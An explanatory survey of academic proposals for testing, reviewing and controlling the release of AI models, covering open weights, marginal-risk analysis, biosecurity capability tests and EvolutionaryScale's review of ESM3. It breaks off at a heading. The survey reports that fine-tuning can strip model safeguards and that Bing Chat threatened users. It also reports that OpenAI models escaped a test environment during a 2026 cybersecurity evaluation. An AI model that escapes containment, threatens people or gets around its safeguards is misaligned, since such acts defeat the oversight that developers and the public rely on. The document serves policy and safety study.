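# Testing and Review of AI Models Before Publication: What Academic Researchers Have Proposed

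## What it means to publish an AI model

Publishing an AI model means making the model, or the means to rebuild it, available to people outside the team that made it. Most of the literature calls this "release". A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to do something, such as continue a text, produce an image or predict the shape of a protein. AI researchers have long had strong norms in favour of sharing their work, and what should happen before a model is released became a public dispute only in February 2019, when the company OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes how the decision split the field. Academic researchers have since proposed a range of tests, reviews and access rules.

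These proposals respond to the worry that many models are dual-use, meaning that people can use the same ability for beneficial or harmful purposes. The US National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records an example that Sean Ekins, who owns a drug-discovery company, gave at a workshop in April 2025. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) He and his colleagues took a model they had built to find medicines and used it to design molecules with properties like those of the nerve agent VX. Biological AI models, which train mainly on data such as DNA or protein sequences, raise the same concern. They feature heavily in the recent debate because they come mostly from academic groups.

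### What a developer can publish

The core of a trained model is its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the program's outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and code to run them can use the model without repeating the training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A model has open weights when its developer posts them for anyone to download, run and modify. The press often calls such models open source, usually wrongly, because most developers who post weights don't release the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them.

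Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on new data. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less computing than the original training. Developers use it to adapt a general model to, for example, legal drafting or a minority language. It can also strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, or restore an ability that the developer tried to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.

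*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) divides what a developer can release, of which weights are only one part, into direct and indirect assets. Direct assets let people use an existing model. In the most restricted form of access, the developer runs an experiment for an outside researcher and returns the results. An application programming interface (API) is less restricted. It lets other people's programs send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor the traffic and cut off a user. Releasing the weights is the least restricted form. Indirect assets let people build a model. They are the paper that describes it, the code for training and for processing data, the training data, and the computing power.

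On this account, a paper is already a form of release. If it included enough detail, a well-funded group could rebuild the model from it, and withholding the weights would achieve little. Liang and colleagues think that most papers leave out too much for this to work. The difference between releasing the training details and releasing the weights must also depend on the cost of training. Few people can afford to use the training details of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university group that publishes the code and data for a small model has nearly published the model itself.

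Developers can also choose who receives an asset and when. Liang and colleagues describe widening circles of recipients, from trusted colleagues to applicants the developer approves and then the general public. Controlled access means that the developer or a custodian decides who may use a model and how. Biosecurity authors call much the same thing "managed access", and AI governance authors call it "structured access". Complete openness was never the usual practice. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that few researchers or laboratories always publish a system that others can run, and that many leave out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

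### Why nobody can take open weights back

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button". A download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. The developer cannot see what people do with those copies or reliably repair them. A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault once for everybody, but people who run downloaded copies get the fix only if they choose to install it.

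Altered copies spread in the same way. A skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and repost it, and users who lack the skill to do this themselves can then download the result. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous thing a well-resourced group could turn it into, rather than by how it behaves at release.

Handing weights to a small group carries some of the same risk. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop, speaking of research products such as biological design systems. Another participant described a "fundamental asymmetry" in which a developer can repeatedly revisit a decision to hold something back but can never reverse a decision to share it openly. That gives an undecided developer a reason to wait, but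 not a decisive one, because a vaccine study held up for two years cannot recover the lost time.

### The journal route and the preprint route

At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison described two routes by which biological models reach the public. On the journal route, a publisher screens the manuscript, other scientists review it, and the model typically comes out with the final paper. On the preprint route, authors post the manuscript on a public server after a quick screening, and peer review follows later. They can release weights, code and data before submission, with the preprint or later, on virtually any platform. Some developers take neither route and put the model on their own website. Gitter said that many people who build these tools do not care about publications and "have completely sidestepped this entire process".

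The preprint server arXiv, where much AI research first appears, receives about 20,000 papers a month and posts them without peer review. Two servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, do screen for dangerous material and escalate doubtful cases. But screening a manuscript gives a server no control over weights that its authors have already posted elsewhere. Journals are in a weaker position still, because their reviewers may be looking at a model that people downloaded months ago.

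Journals, the publication route with the most review, generally expect authors to publish data and code with the paper, so authors need a reason to withhold anything. Valda Vinson, of the journal *Science*, listed only three kinds of exception. Editors often reject claims of commercial secrecy, accept privacy as a reason, and consider biosecurity concerns case by case.

Workshop participants disagreed on how much the outlet matters. Some thought code repositories riskier than journals because anyone can copy a project there and build on it within minutes. Others answered that much of the code on those sites is poor and hard to run, and that the danger comes from the few well-maintained projects.

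### The stages at which a check could occur

By the time a journal reviews a model, the research project is nearly finished. Other people could examine the model earlier, and the proposals differ largely in who would do so and when.

| Stage | Who could check | What they could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public agencies, foundations, investors | Whether the likely benefits justify the risks |
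| Design | The research team and its institution | Intended abilities, size of the model, planned form of release |
| Data collection | The team, data repositories | Hazardous material in the training data |
| Training | The team | Unexpected abilities, and how well safeguards take hold |
| Testing | The team, outside evaluators | What the model can do, and what fine-tuning could make it do |
| Submission | Journals, conferences, preprint servers | The manuscript and the code, data or weights that go with it |
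| Release | The developer, hosting platforms | Which assets go to whom, and on what terms |
| Afterwards | Hosting platforms, developers, users | Altered copies and reports of misuse |

Checking before training leaves many options open. A funder can decline a proposal, or a team can leave out a dangerous dataset, before anyone relies on the model. But reviewers have little information at this stage, because the model cannot be measured yet and some abilities appear unexpectedly during training. The developer can measure the model after training, but measurements made after an open release mostly help with the next model.

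Several speakers at the National Academies workshop thought that early checks were better on balance. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan scientist who sat on the first US advisory board for biosecurity, called the publication stage "way too late". He said most reviewers at that stage do not know what to look for, and he wanted to avoid authors taking a refused paper from journal to journal until one accepts it. Girish Patangay, of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which both funds and builds biological models, was less sure that funders could do the checking, since researchers know their own systems far better. These are the opinions of experienced individuals, which the National Academies did not endorse, and nobody at the workshop presented a comparison of early and late checks.

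Developers can apply safeguards at more than one stage. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM3, and its general procedure also includes internal tests and a review by outside experts. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, spread its checks for its model GLM-5.3 over the later stages. According to the framework, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered an API, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

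The decision to build a model is also separate from the later decision to share it. Some workshop participants thought that certain research is worth doing but not worth publishing.

### What the disagreement is about

Whittlestone and Ovadya found the conflict between openness and caution in the Montréal Declaration (2018), a list of ten principles for the responsible development of AI. AI research "should remain open and accessible to all" under its principle of democratic participation, but "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination" under its principle of prudence if misuse would endanger public health or safety and is highly probable. A developer with a risky model cannot fully follow both principles. The principle of prudence also leaves out misuse that is unlikely but catastrophic, because it applies only when misuse is highly probable.

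Some people value openness for its own sake and will reject any restriction. But Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of the disagreement over how to weigh the two principles comes from different beliefs about facts. They offered this as a hypothesis, without survey evidence, and named three kinds of belief.

Some arguments about publishing AI models concern risk. People who favour restriction worry first about malicious users, while those who favour openness see a danger in restriction too, because it could exclude people and leave a few wealthy research groups and nations in control of the technology.

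Beliefs about efficacy concern whether holding a model back prevents any harm. Sceptics expect another group to build and release the same thing soon. Others reply that even a delay can help if defenders use the time, as software makers do when security researchers tell them about a flaw before telling the public. Researchers now often frame the sceptics' point in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with what people could already do without it. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one over many releases.

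The remaining kind is about future needs. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to build review procedures now, even if present models do not need them, while someone who thinks such systems are far off can reasonably wait. The case for starting now has grown stronger since 2019. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and advanced open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It is now hard to argue that review procedures for general-purpose models can wait, though this may not hold for a small university model trained on protein data.

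The other two disagreements are still open. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the same tension in newer terms, saying that making some models' weights public might enable acute misuse, while keeping other models closed might hold back science or concentrate power.

Researchers have proposed five main positions, which a developer can partly combine. Supporters of open release by default want developers to publish their models unless someone can name a specific reason not to. Others would make release depend on tests for capabilities of concern, which are specific abilities, named in advance, that could enable large-scale harm. Advocates of controlled access would let outsiders use a risky model only on terms set by the developer or a custodian, often with staged release, in which access widens step by step. Proponents of review at publication would involve conference reviewers, journal editors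 or a dedicated board, such as the one that Liang and colleagues proposed. Some would hold the review before training begins, with a funder or a university committee weighing the risks and benefits of a planned model as an institutional review board does for research on human subjects.

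## The case for open release by default

The most detailed academic case for openness is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). A foundation model is a large model that other developers can adapt to many tasks, and it counts as open here if its weights are widely available. The paper's 25 authors include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Percy Liang of Stanford. Several others worked for organizations that were publishing open language models, including Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI and Joelle Pineau of Meta, which makes the Llama models. These employers had an interest in openness, though the authors wrote in their own names.

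In biology, Anthony Gitter took the same position at the National Academies workshop in 2025. He wanted "open science by default, unless there's very, very specific needs to have controlled access". This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model, whereas *Beyond the Binary* would make openness depend on demonstrated safety.

### The benefits that supporters expect

People who have a model's weights can look for faults that its developer missed or chose not to report. Tse and colleagues add that outside testers can attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use, which is more realistic than sending questions to a closed one. Some of what testers learn also applies to closed models. Kapoor and colleagues list a 2023 project in which researchers used open models to develop attacks on safeguards and found that the attacks also worked on closed models.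 Criminals could use the same method. Publishing the weights also doesn't guarantee scrutiny, because somebody still has to do the testing.

Open weights also make it easier to repeat an experiment. A researcher can keep a downloaded model for years, whereas companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody outside the company can check the earlier results. Some research can't be done on a closed model at all. One group that was simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech, needed a model without safety filters. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, often needs the weights.

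The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, gives a recent example of lost access in *Model Panic*. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. Anyone running a downloaded model could have kept working.

But some research needs more than a model's weights. Researchers need the training data to find out whether a model picked up a bias from it, or to check whether a test's questions were already in it, which would inflate the score. Kapoor and colleagues name EleutherAI's Pythia models and the BLOOM model as exceptions that came with more of this material. Two years later, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) made the same complaint in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), which calls for fully open-source models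 for science and society.

Another argument for open release is that it lets more people develop and use AI. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 computing prices. Few university groups could pay that, but many can afford to fine-tune an existing model, and researchers have done so to improve performance in languages such as Thai. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions could miss out on the benefits of AI.

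The argument about power concerns both market competition and who sets the rules. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for every user, much as a social media company decides what people may post. Others can change an open model to suit their own standards and build competing products on it. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about "monoculture", in which many products depend on one model and share its faults. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same kinds of processor.

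This argument has weak points, some of which its supporters concede. Open models do little to reduce concentration among the companies that make chips and rent out computing power. Developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, so they lack information that developers of closed models use to improve their products. Kapoor and colleagues say the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Open models can also create their own monoculture. Tse and colleagues point out that if a few open models underlie many applications, a flaw in one spreads to all the products built on it.

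By 2026 the worry about power extended to governments. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes concern that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to improve safety. This concern followed a public clash over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. An open letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) makes a more commercial case, asking the United States to build an open ecosystem that expands access and competition. Microsoft stands to gain from such an ecosystem because it rents out computers on which customers can run open models.

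*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers could get many of the benefits of open release without making a model's weights downloadable, by giving outsiders other forms of access or by publishing smaller and less capable models instead. Other forms of access work fairly well for scrutiny, because an evaluator with temporary access can still find faults. They work less well for a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment in five years, or for a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere.

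### Marginal risk in six steps

Even large benefits don't settle whether to release a particular model, because the release might also cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues want to judge that harm by its marginal risk, and they limit their analysis to intentional misuse. They adapted a method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. Their version has six steps:

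1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a government.
2. Establish the existing risk. People already send scam emails and spread disinformation, so the analyst needs to know how much of this happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child abuse images.
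4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. A model adds little if it repeats biological facts from Wikipedia or writes scam emails that filters already catch. It adds more if it allows a new kind of harm or produces more material than the police can handle.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. People can improve old defences or build new ones, sometimes with the help of open models.
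6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A forecast may depend on how fast models improve, for example, or how quickly criminals adopt them.

The result depends heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. An open model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, but they want analysts to check how well the closed model's safeguards work instead of assuming they are effective. In biology, the alternative may be older software. Gitter told the National Academies workshop that some non-AI tools perform about as well as AI models on certain tasks, such as predicting the traits of viruses, and suggested using these tools as benchmarks.

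This approach caught on quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. But people who agree on the method can still disagree about the size of the risk, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

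The six steps are not enough on their own to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, or to account for the downsides of not releasing a model. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Making openness the default therefore requires a separate argument. Supporters argue that the benefits are broad and likely, while most of the harms are still unproven.

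### What earlier studies had shown

Kapoor and colleagues then looked at seven kinds of misuse that people had linked to open models. For each, they chose one earlier study and checked how many of the six steps it covered. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six. The table gives each study's score for the fourth step, the evidence of added risk.

| Misuse | Evidence of added risk | Reason for the score |
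|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | The study did not examine whether open models get past the protections in email services and operating systems |
| Malicious software | None | It made no comparison with closed models or information on the internet |
| Disinformation | None | It showed that models make text cheaper to produce, but not that the text works or is cheap to distribute |
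| Pandemic pathogens | None | It made no comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Partial | It made little direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Partial | It linked growth in these services to open models, but did not compare them with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | It found that most of the computer-generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion models |

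These scores are weaker evidence about the danger of open models than they may seem. Kapoor and colleagues used their own judgement to score one study for each kind of misuse, and some of those studies never set out to compare open models with anything. They acknowledge that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily a flawed one. If a study fails to show added risk, that risk could still be substantial.

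They had slightly more evidence on biology. They cite two experiments from January 2024, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The models tested are now old. By 2025, as described above, several companies could no longer rule out that their newest models would help novices.

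### Two worked cases: software flaws and intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full and reached opposite conclusions. One was the use of models to find security flaws in software. The attackers could be individuals, small groups or governments, and they start with an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. But automated tools for finding flaws existed long before language models, such as "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, pay outsiders to report them, and build systems in layers so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

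In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose. They also doubted that closed models were much safer. When they gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, both found it. A company would struggle to block such requests, since a programmer fixing the code would ask the same question as an attacker. The models were also already helping defenders, for example by enabling a popular fuzzing tool to test more code. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

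The other case was sexually explicit images of real people, made without their consent. This too was an old problem. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 with simpler AI. Open image models made the problem worse because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and someone with no technical skill could then use the result. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but users easily got around the filters on Stable Diffusion after its open release in August 2022. By early 2024 there were several documented incidents with real victims.

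These deepfakes are hard to defend against because many of the models that make them run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so recalling the models is not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against websites that distribute the images and against models specially adapted to make them. They judged the marginal risk considerable, and some strong defenders of open weights agree. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* concedes that open image models have already crossed a red line by making these deepfakes easy to produce.

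The second conclusion still holds, but the one about software is out of date, because models can now do far more than spot a flaw in a short piece of code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. The models combined several "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Those models were closed, so the incident is not direct evidence about open ones. But five days before the disclosure, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptical observers considered roughly equal to the best public models of early 2026.

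The comparison with closed models has changed too. In 2024, a closed model and an open one both answered the question about the flawed code. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safeguards that pass risky cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to the Stimson Center. If those safeguards work, an equally capable open model would add more risk than it would have in 2024, because anyone who downloads it can remove its restrictions.

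The assumption that defenders will stay ahead is the hardest to judge. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. According to Interconnects, it is unclear how much of the most important software people can repair during the months when only a chosen few have a model as strong as Claude Mythos. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, warns that restrictions also hurt defenders by making it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to develop new defences. So large companies with early access may be the only defenders who stay ahead. It would be wrong to keep citing the 2024 finding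 of low risk, but these developments do not establish that the risk from open models is high.

### When supporters accept restrictions

Supporters of this position accept that some risks justify intervention. Kapoor and colleagues say that governments can consider further measures once research shows a large enough marginal risk, but their example is strengthening the systems an attacker would target rather than withholding weights. For intimate images, they would likewise act against the images and the specially adapted models while leaving general image models available.

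An earlier brief by many of the same people, Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), explains part of the reason. Some governments were considering licences for models that take a lot of computing power to train. These would have missed the image models behind the best-documented harms, which need far less. The brief also opposes making developers liable for what people do with altered copies of their models, because this would burden open developers much more, since they have no control over those copies.

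Gitter would restrict more than this. He accepts controlled access when there is a specific need for it, and he told the National Academies workshop that some research may be too harmful to do at all. He also wants developers to consult a broad group of outside experts before release and to draw up a questionnaire about the risks. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale called openness a central principle of science. He said the company's precaution of leaving viral sequences out of ESM3's training data made the model worse at predicting viral fitness, and so less useful to people developing vaccines. The company will consider including such data in future models.

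Researchers disagree less about weaker models. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Many university models fall into this group, though someone still has to establish that a given model does.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Releasing models openly until someone shows added risk is fair only if critics can get the evidence they need. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that critics often cannot get it. They are writing about AI policy in general, and they particularly criticize *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani, Liang, Pineau and 14 others, which proposes that governments require a "high evidentiary standard" before adopting policies that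 commit them heavily.

Casper and colleagues object that AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. They add that a clean safety record can be misleading, as the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors also had company ties that it did not at first disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

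Supporters of openness point out that anyone with enough computing power can download an open model's weights and test what it can do, without asking the company's permission. But outsiders get this access only after the release, when it is too late to reverse it. Evidence of misuse is also harder to collect when the developer cannot monitor the copies. A lack of recorded harm could mean that little harm is happening or that nobody can detect it.

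Supporters also want more evidence, rather than relying only on its absence. Kapoor and colleagues ask governments to fund research into the risks of open models and to keep it independent of the companies that make them. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* calls for model evaluations and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that it doesn't say how regulators should bring these about.

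The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because rules that make developers assess risks, admit independent evaluators and report the results would produce the missing evidence. A ban on publishing weights is substantive regulation, while a requirement to test a model and disclose the findings is process regulation. Someone who favours open release by default could therefore support mandatory testing without agreeing that a model must pass the test before its developer can publish it.

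## The case for passing tests before release

Some researchers think whether a developer can release a model should depend on test results. They would test the models most likely to have dangerous abilities and restrict any that turn out to have them.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues made this case for biological AI models in *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in 2024. The ten authors worked mostly on public health, medicine and law at Johns Hopkins and Stanford. Three of them had also helped to create one such model, Evo, which was trained on genomes.

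### Making the tests compulsory

Many developers had already promised to develop tests for dangerous abilities and to run them before releasing a model. By August 2024, 175 people had signed these voluntary commitments, called Responsible AI x Biodesign, according to Pillay (2024), in *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn*. Bloomfield and colleagues thought the commitments were important but inadequate. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, people who build models often know little about biosecurity, and there was no standard way to assess the risk. They pointed out that nobody relies on voluntary promises alone to protect human subjects or to keep live Ebola virus safely in the laboratory.

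They wanted the law to cover only two classes of model at first. The first was models trained on a very large amount of biological data with a very large amount of computing, with an example threshold of 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The second was models that used less computing but learned from especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking the genes of viruses to their potential for causing a pandemic. All other models would stay outside the rules because, they argued, an attempt to control a vast range of AI research "would likely do more harm than good".

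The choice of threshold affects which models are covered. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 US executive order on AI, which also set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower at 10^23. By early 2025 at least two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, had passed the lower threshold. The government revoked the order in January 2025, so its thresholds no longer apply. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), where several of the authors work, recommended that the US government also scrutinize any model whose developers claim it has a capability of concern. This would catch a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold misses, but it would also give developers a reason to claim less about what their models can do.

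Under the *Science* proposal, a federal agency could have a covered model independently evaluated before release and impose safety measures if necessary, such as limiting who can use the model or allowing access only through an API. Officials would start from a presumption of openness. The rules would apply to companies as well as to groups with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules. They found that 58% of the publications in a database of biological models had at least one author in the United States. That made the country a promising place to start, but American law would not cover many models.

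Some scientists would rather check at the point where a digital design becomes physical, by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Bloomfield and colleagues support a legal requirement to screen, which no country had at the time, but they also want models tested before release because they do not think screening would stop every dangerous order.

They argued that the data and methods needed to build a dangerous model might already exist. They did not claim that the models of 2024 were dangerous, and expected them to pass the tests. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University objected that researchers must understand what these models can do before anyone regulates them. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were similarly sceptical about the near-term risks of biological AI tools,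 and about their benefits, though many expected their views to change. These doubts are a reason not to restrict models today, but a much weaker reason not to test them, since tests are one way to get the understanding that Ouagrham-Gormley wants.

### Which abilities to look for

A law that requires tests has to specify what the tests are for. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) bases its answer on US policy for laboratory research that could cause serious harm through accident or misuse. Biologists have argued for decades about which experiments fit that description, and the government updated its policy in 2024. The policy lists experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment. The paper describes what an AI model would have to do to help someone achieve each outcome.

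The policy has two categories. Category 1 covers nine kinds of outcome for pathogens and toxins in general, including greater spread or severity, a wider range of hosts, and resistance to treatment or detection. Category 2 covers pathogens that could cause a pandemic in humans, including making them more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity. The matching AI capabilities range from predicting or designing such traits to helping with laboratory work. Pannu and colleagues describe these capabilities as examples, and in 2025 they considered only one fully realised and scientifically validated.

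Pannu and colleagues would test for the Category 2 capabilities first. A toxin or a pathogen that doesn't pass from person to person can kill many people, but the harm is limited to those exposed. A pathogen that spreads can keep causing harm long after its release, and the measures needed to contain it are harmful too. They acknowledge that this order departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, less serious accidents. Part of their defense is that evaluators cannot test a model for every possible harm. Anita Cicero, who co-wrote both papers, told Pillay that pandemic risk should be "some kind of floor", the least that any review would cover.

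Pannu and colleagues also chose to build the tests around capabilities rather than a list of named pathogens. Lists are easy to follow and still work well for controlling access to physical samples, but a model might help someone give a dangerous trait to an unlisted organism. A developer who checks only the listed organisms could then underestimate the risk. Tests for capabilities avoid this problem but are harder to write, since "can increase transmissibility" is much vaguer than the name of a virus.

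### Turning a capability into a test

The form of the test depends on the model. Evaluators can test a language model with written questions, but a model that reads and writes DNA can't answer them, so they have to use computational tasks. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2 reused ProteinGym, a set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well such models perform.

Computational tasks can't fully test a biological design, because one that looks good on a computer may fail in a living cell. The usual check is to make the design and try it, but nobody should do this with a suspected pandemic virus. Evaluators therefore use harmless stand-ins, often called peaceful proxies. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a future AI-run laboratory could produce a benign pathogen without human help, as a proxy for a dangerous one. The score could be the percentage of steps that AI had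 fully automated.

A proxy is useful only if success on the harmless task correlates with success on the dangerous one. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a synthetic DNA company, said at the National Academies workshop that this is hard to check because nobody can make the proteins that a model designs and "see if they're excellent weapons". Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could run some of the riskier experiments under strict controls, which would show how accurate the predictions are.

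### A release framework for chatbots

Research teams can test their own models before any law requires it. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) sets out an eight-part framework for teams that build conversational models. The researchers came from Facebook's AI research group, Heriot-Watt University and elsewhere. They focused on three kinds of harm: a chatbot might produce offensive text itself, agree with a user's offensive remarks, or give dangerous advice in an emergency. They applied the framework to two hypothetical releases of the same model.

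| Part | Posting the weights for researchers | Running a small public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Let others reproduce and extend the work | Show people what the model can and cannot do |
| Audience | Mostly people with technical skills, in unknown numbers | The general public, in numbers the team controls |
| Possible impact | Compare with similar earlier projects and imagine misuse | The same |
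| Investigation | Measure how often the model behaves badly | Also run a trial with a smaller, similar audience |
| Wider viewpoints | Consult outside researchers or hold a workshop | Ask trial users |
| Policies | Restrictive licence, release on request, or staged release | Password, minimum age, cap on the number of users |
| Transparency | A "model card" giving uses, limits and test results | A short notice that the user is talking to a machine |
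| Feedback | A monitored web page for problem reports | A way to report problems inside the demo |

For the investigation, Dinan and colleagues published a free set of tests. The automatic tests send a model 180 messages in each of four settings, from pleasant conversation to deliberate provocation, and software checks the replies for offensive language. At least one of three checking tools flagged 13% of GPT-2's replies to pleasant messages and 41% of its replies to abusive ones. For the smaller version of Facebook's BlenderBot, the figures were 1% and 19%.

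But on a separate sample of 500 remarks, the best checking tool caught only 49% of the unsafe ones, and a list of offensive words caught 7%. A low score could therefore mean either that a model behaved well or that the tools missed its unsafe remarks. Dinan and colleagues present the tests as early checks that can reveal particular faults but can't prove that a model has none. Their framework also sets no pass mark. They meant it to guide researchers, and to block a beneficial release only in extreme circumstances, so a team could follow all eight parts and still publish a model that would fail the kind of test Bloomfield and colleagues want.

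### How EvolutionaryScale reviewed ESM3

EvolutionaryScale's procedure for its protein models, which Nick Sofroniew described at the National Academies workshop, comes closer to a real condition of release. Staff first give a model a fixed set of risk-related tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure or how well a variant will function. The tasks include areas of concern such as viral proteins. Staff use harmless proxy tasks to show what the model can do. They also measure whether a precaution, such as leaving out certain training data, reduces the risk.

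Outside experts then judge the model against set criteria. They consider whether it makes harm more likely or misuse easier, and whether the benefits of release to science and public health outweigh the risks. If the model needs safeguards, the company chooses from options that include filtering sequences, offering the model through a controlled API, limiting it to vetted partners, and releasing it in stages. For ESM3, the company filtered the training data, which had the drawback for vaccine research described earlier. Researchers have since run experiments to test how robust this kind of filtering is.

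Sofroniew said EvolutionaryScale's reviewers reached agreement fairly easily. But when Twist Bioscience and Microsoft sought advice on publishing a study of weaknesses in DNA screening, Diggans found that their reviewers disagreed widely because they tolerated different levels of risk. The most cautious had the most influence, since the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Sofroniew thought EvolutionaryScale's reviewers may have agreed because the company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. If so, their agreement is less reassuring, since people can go on using and modifying published weights for years. EvolutionaryScale also recruited the reviewers itself, and this account of the process comes from the company.

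### Deciding who the attacker is

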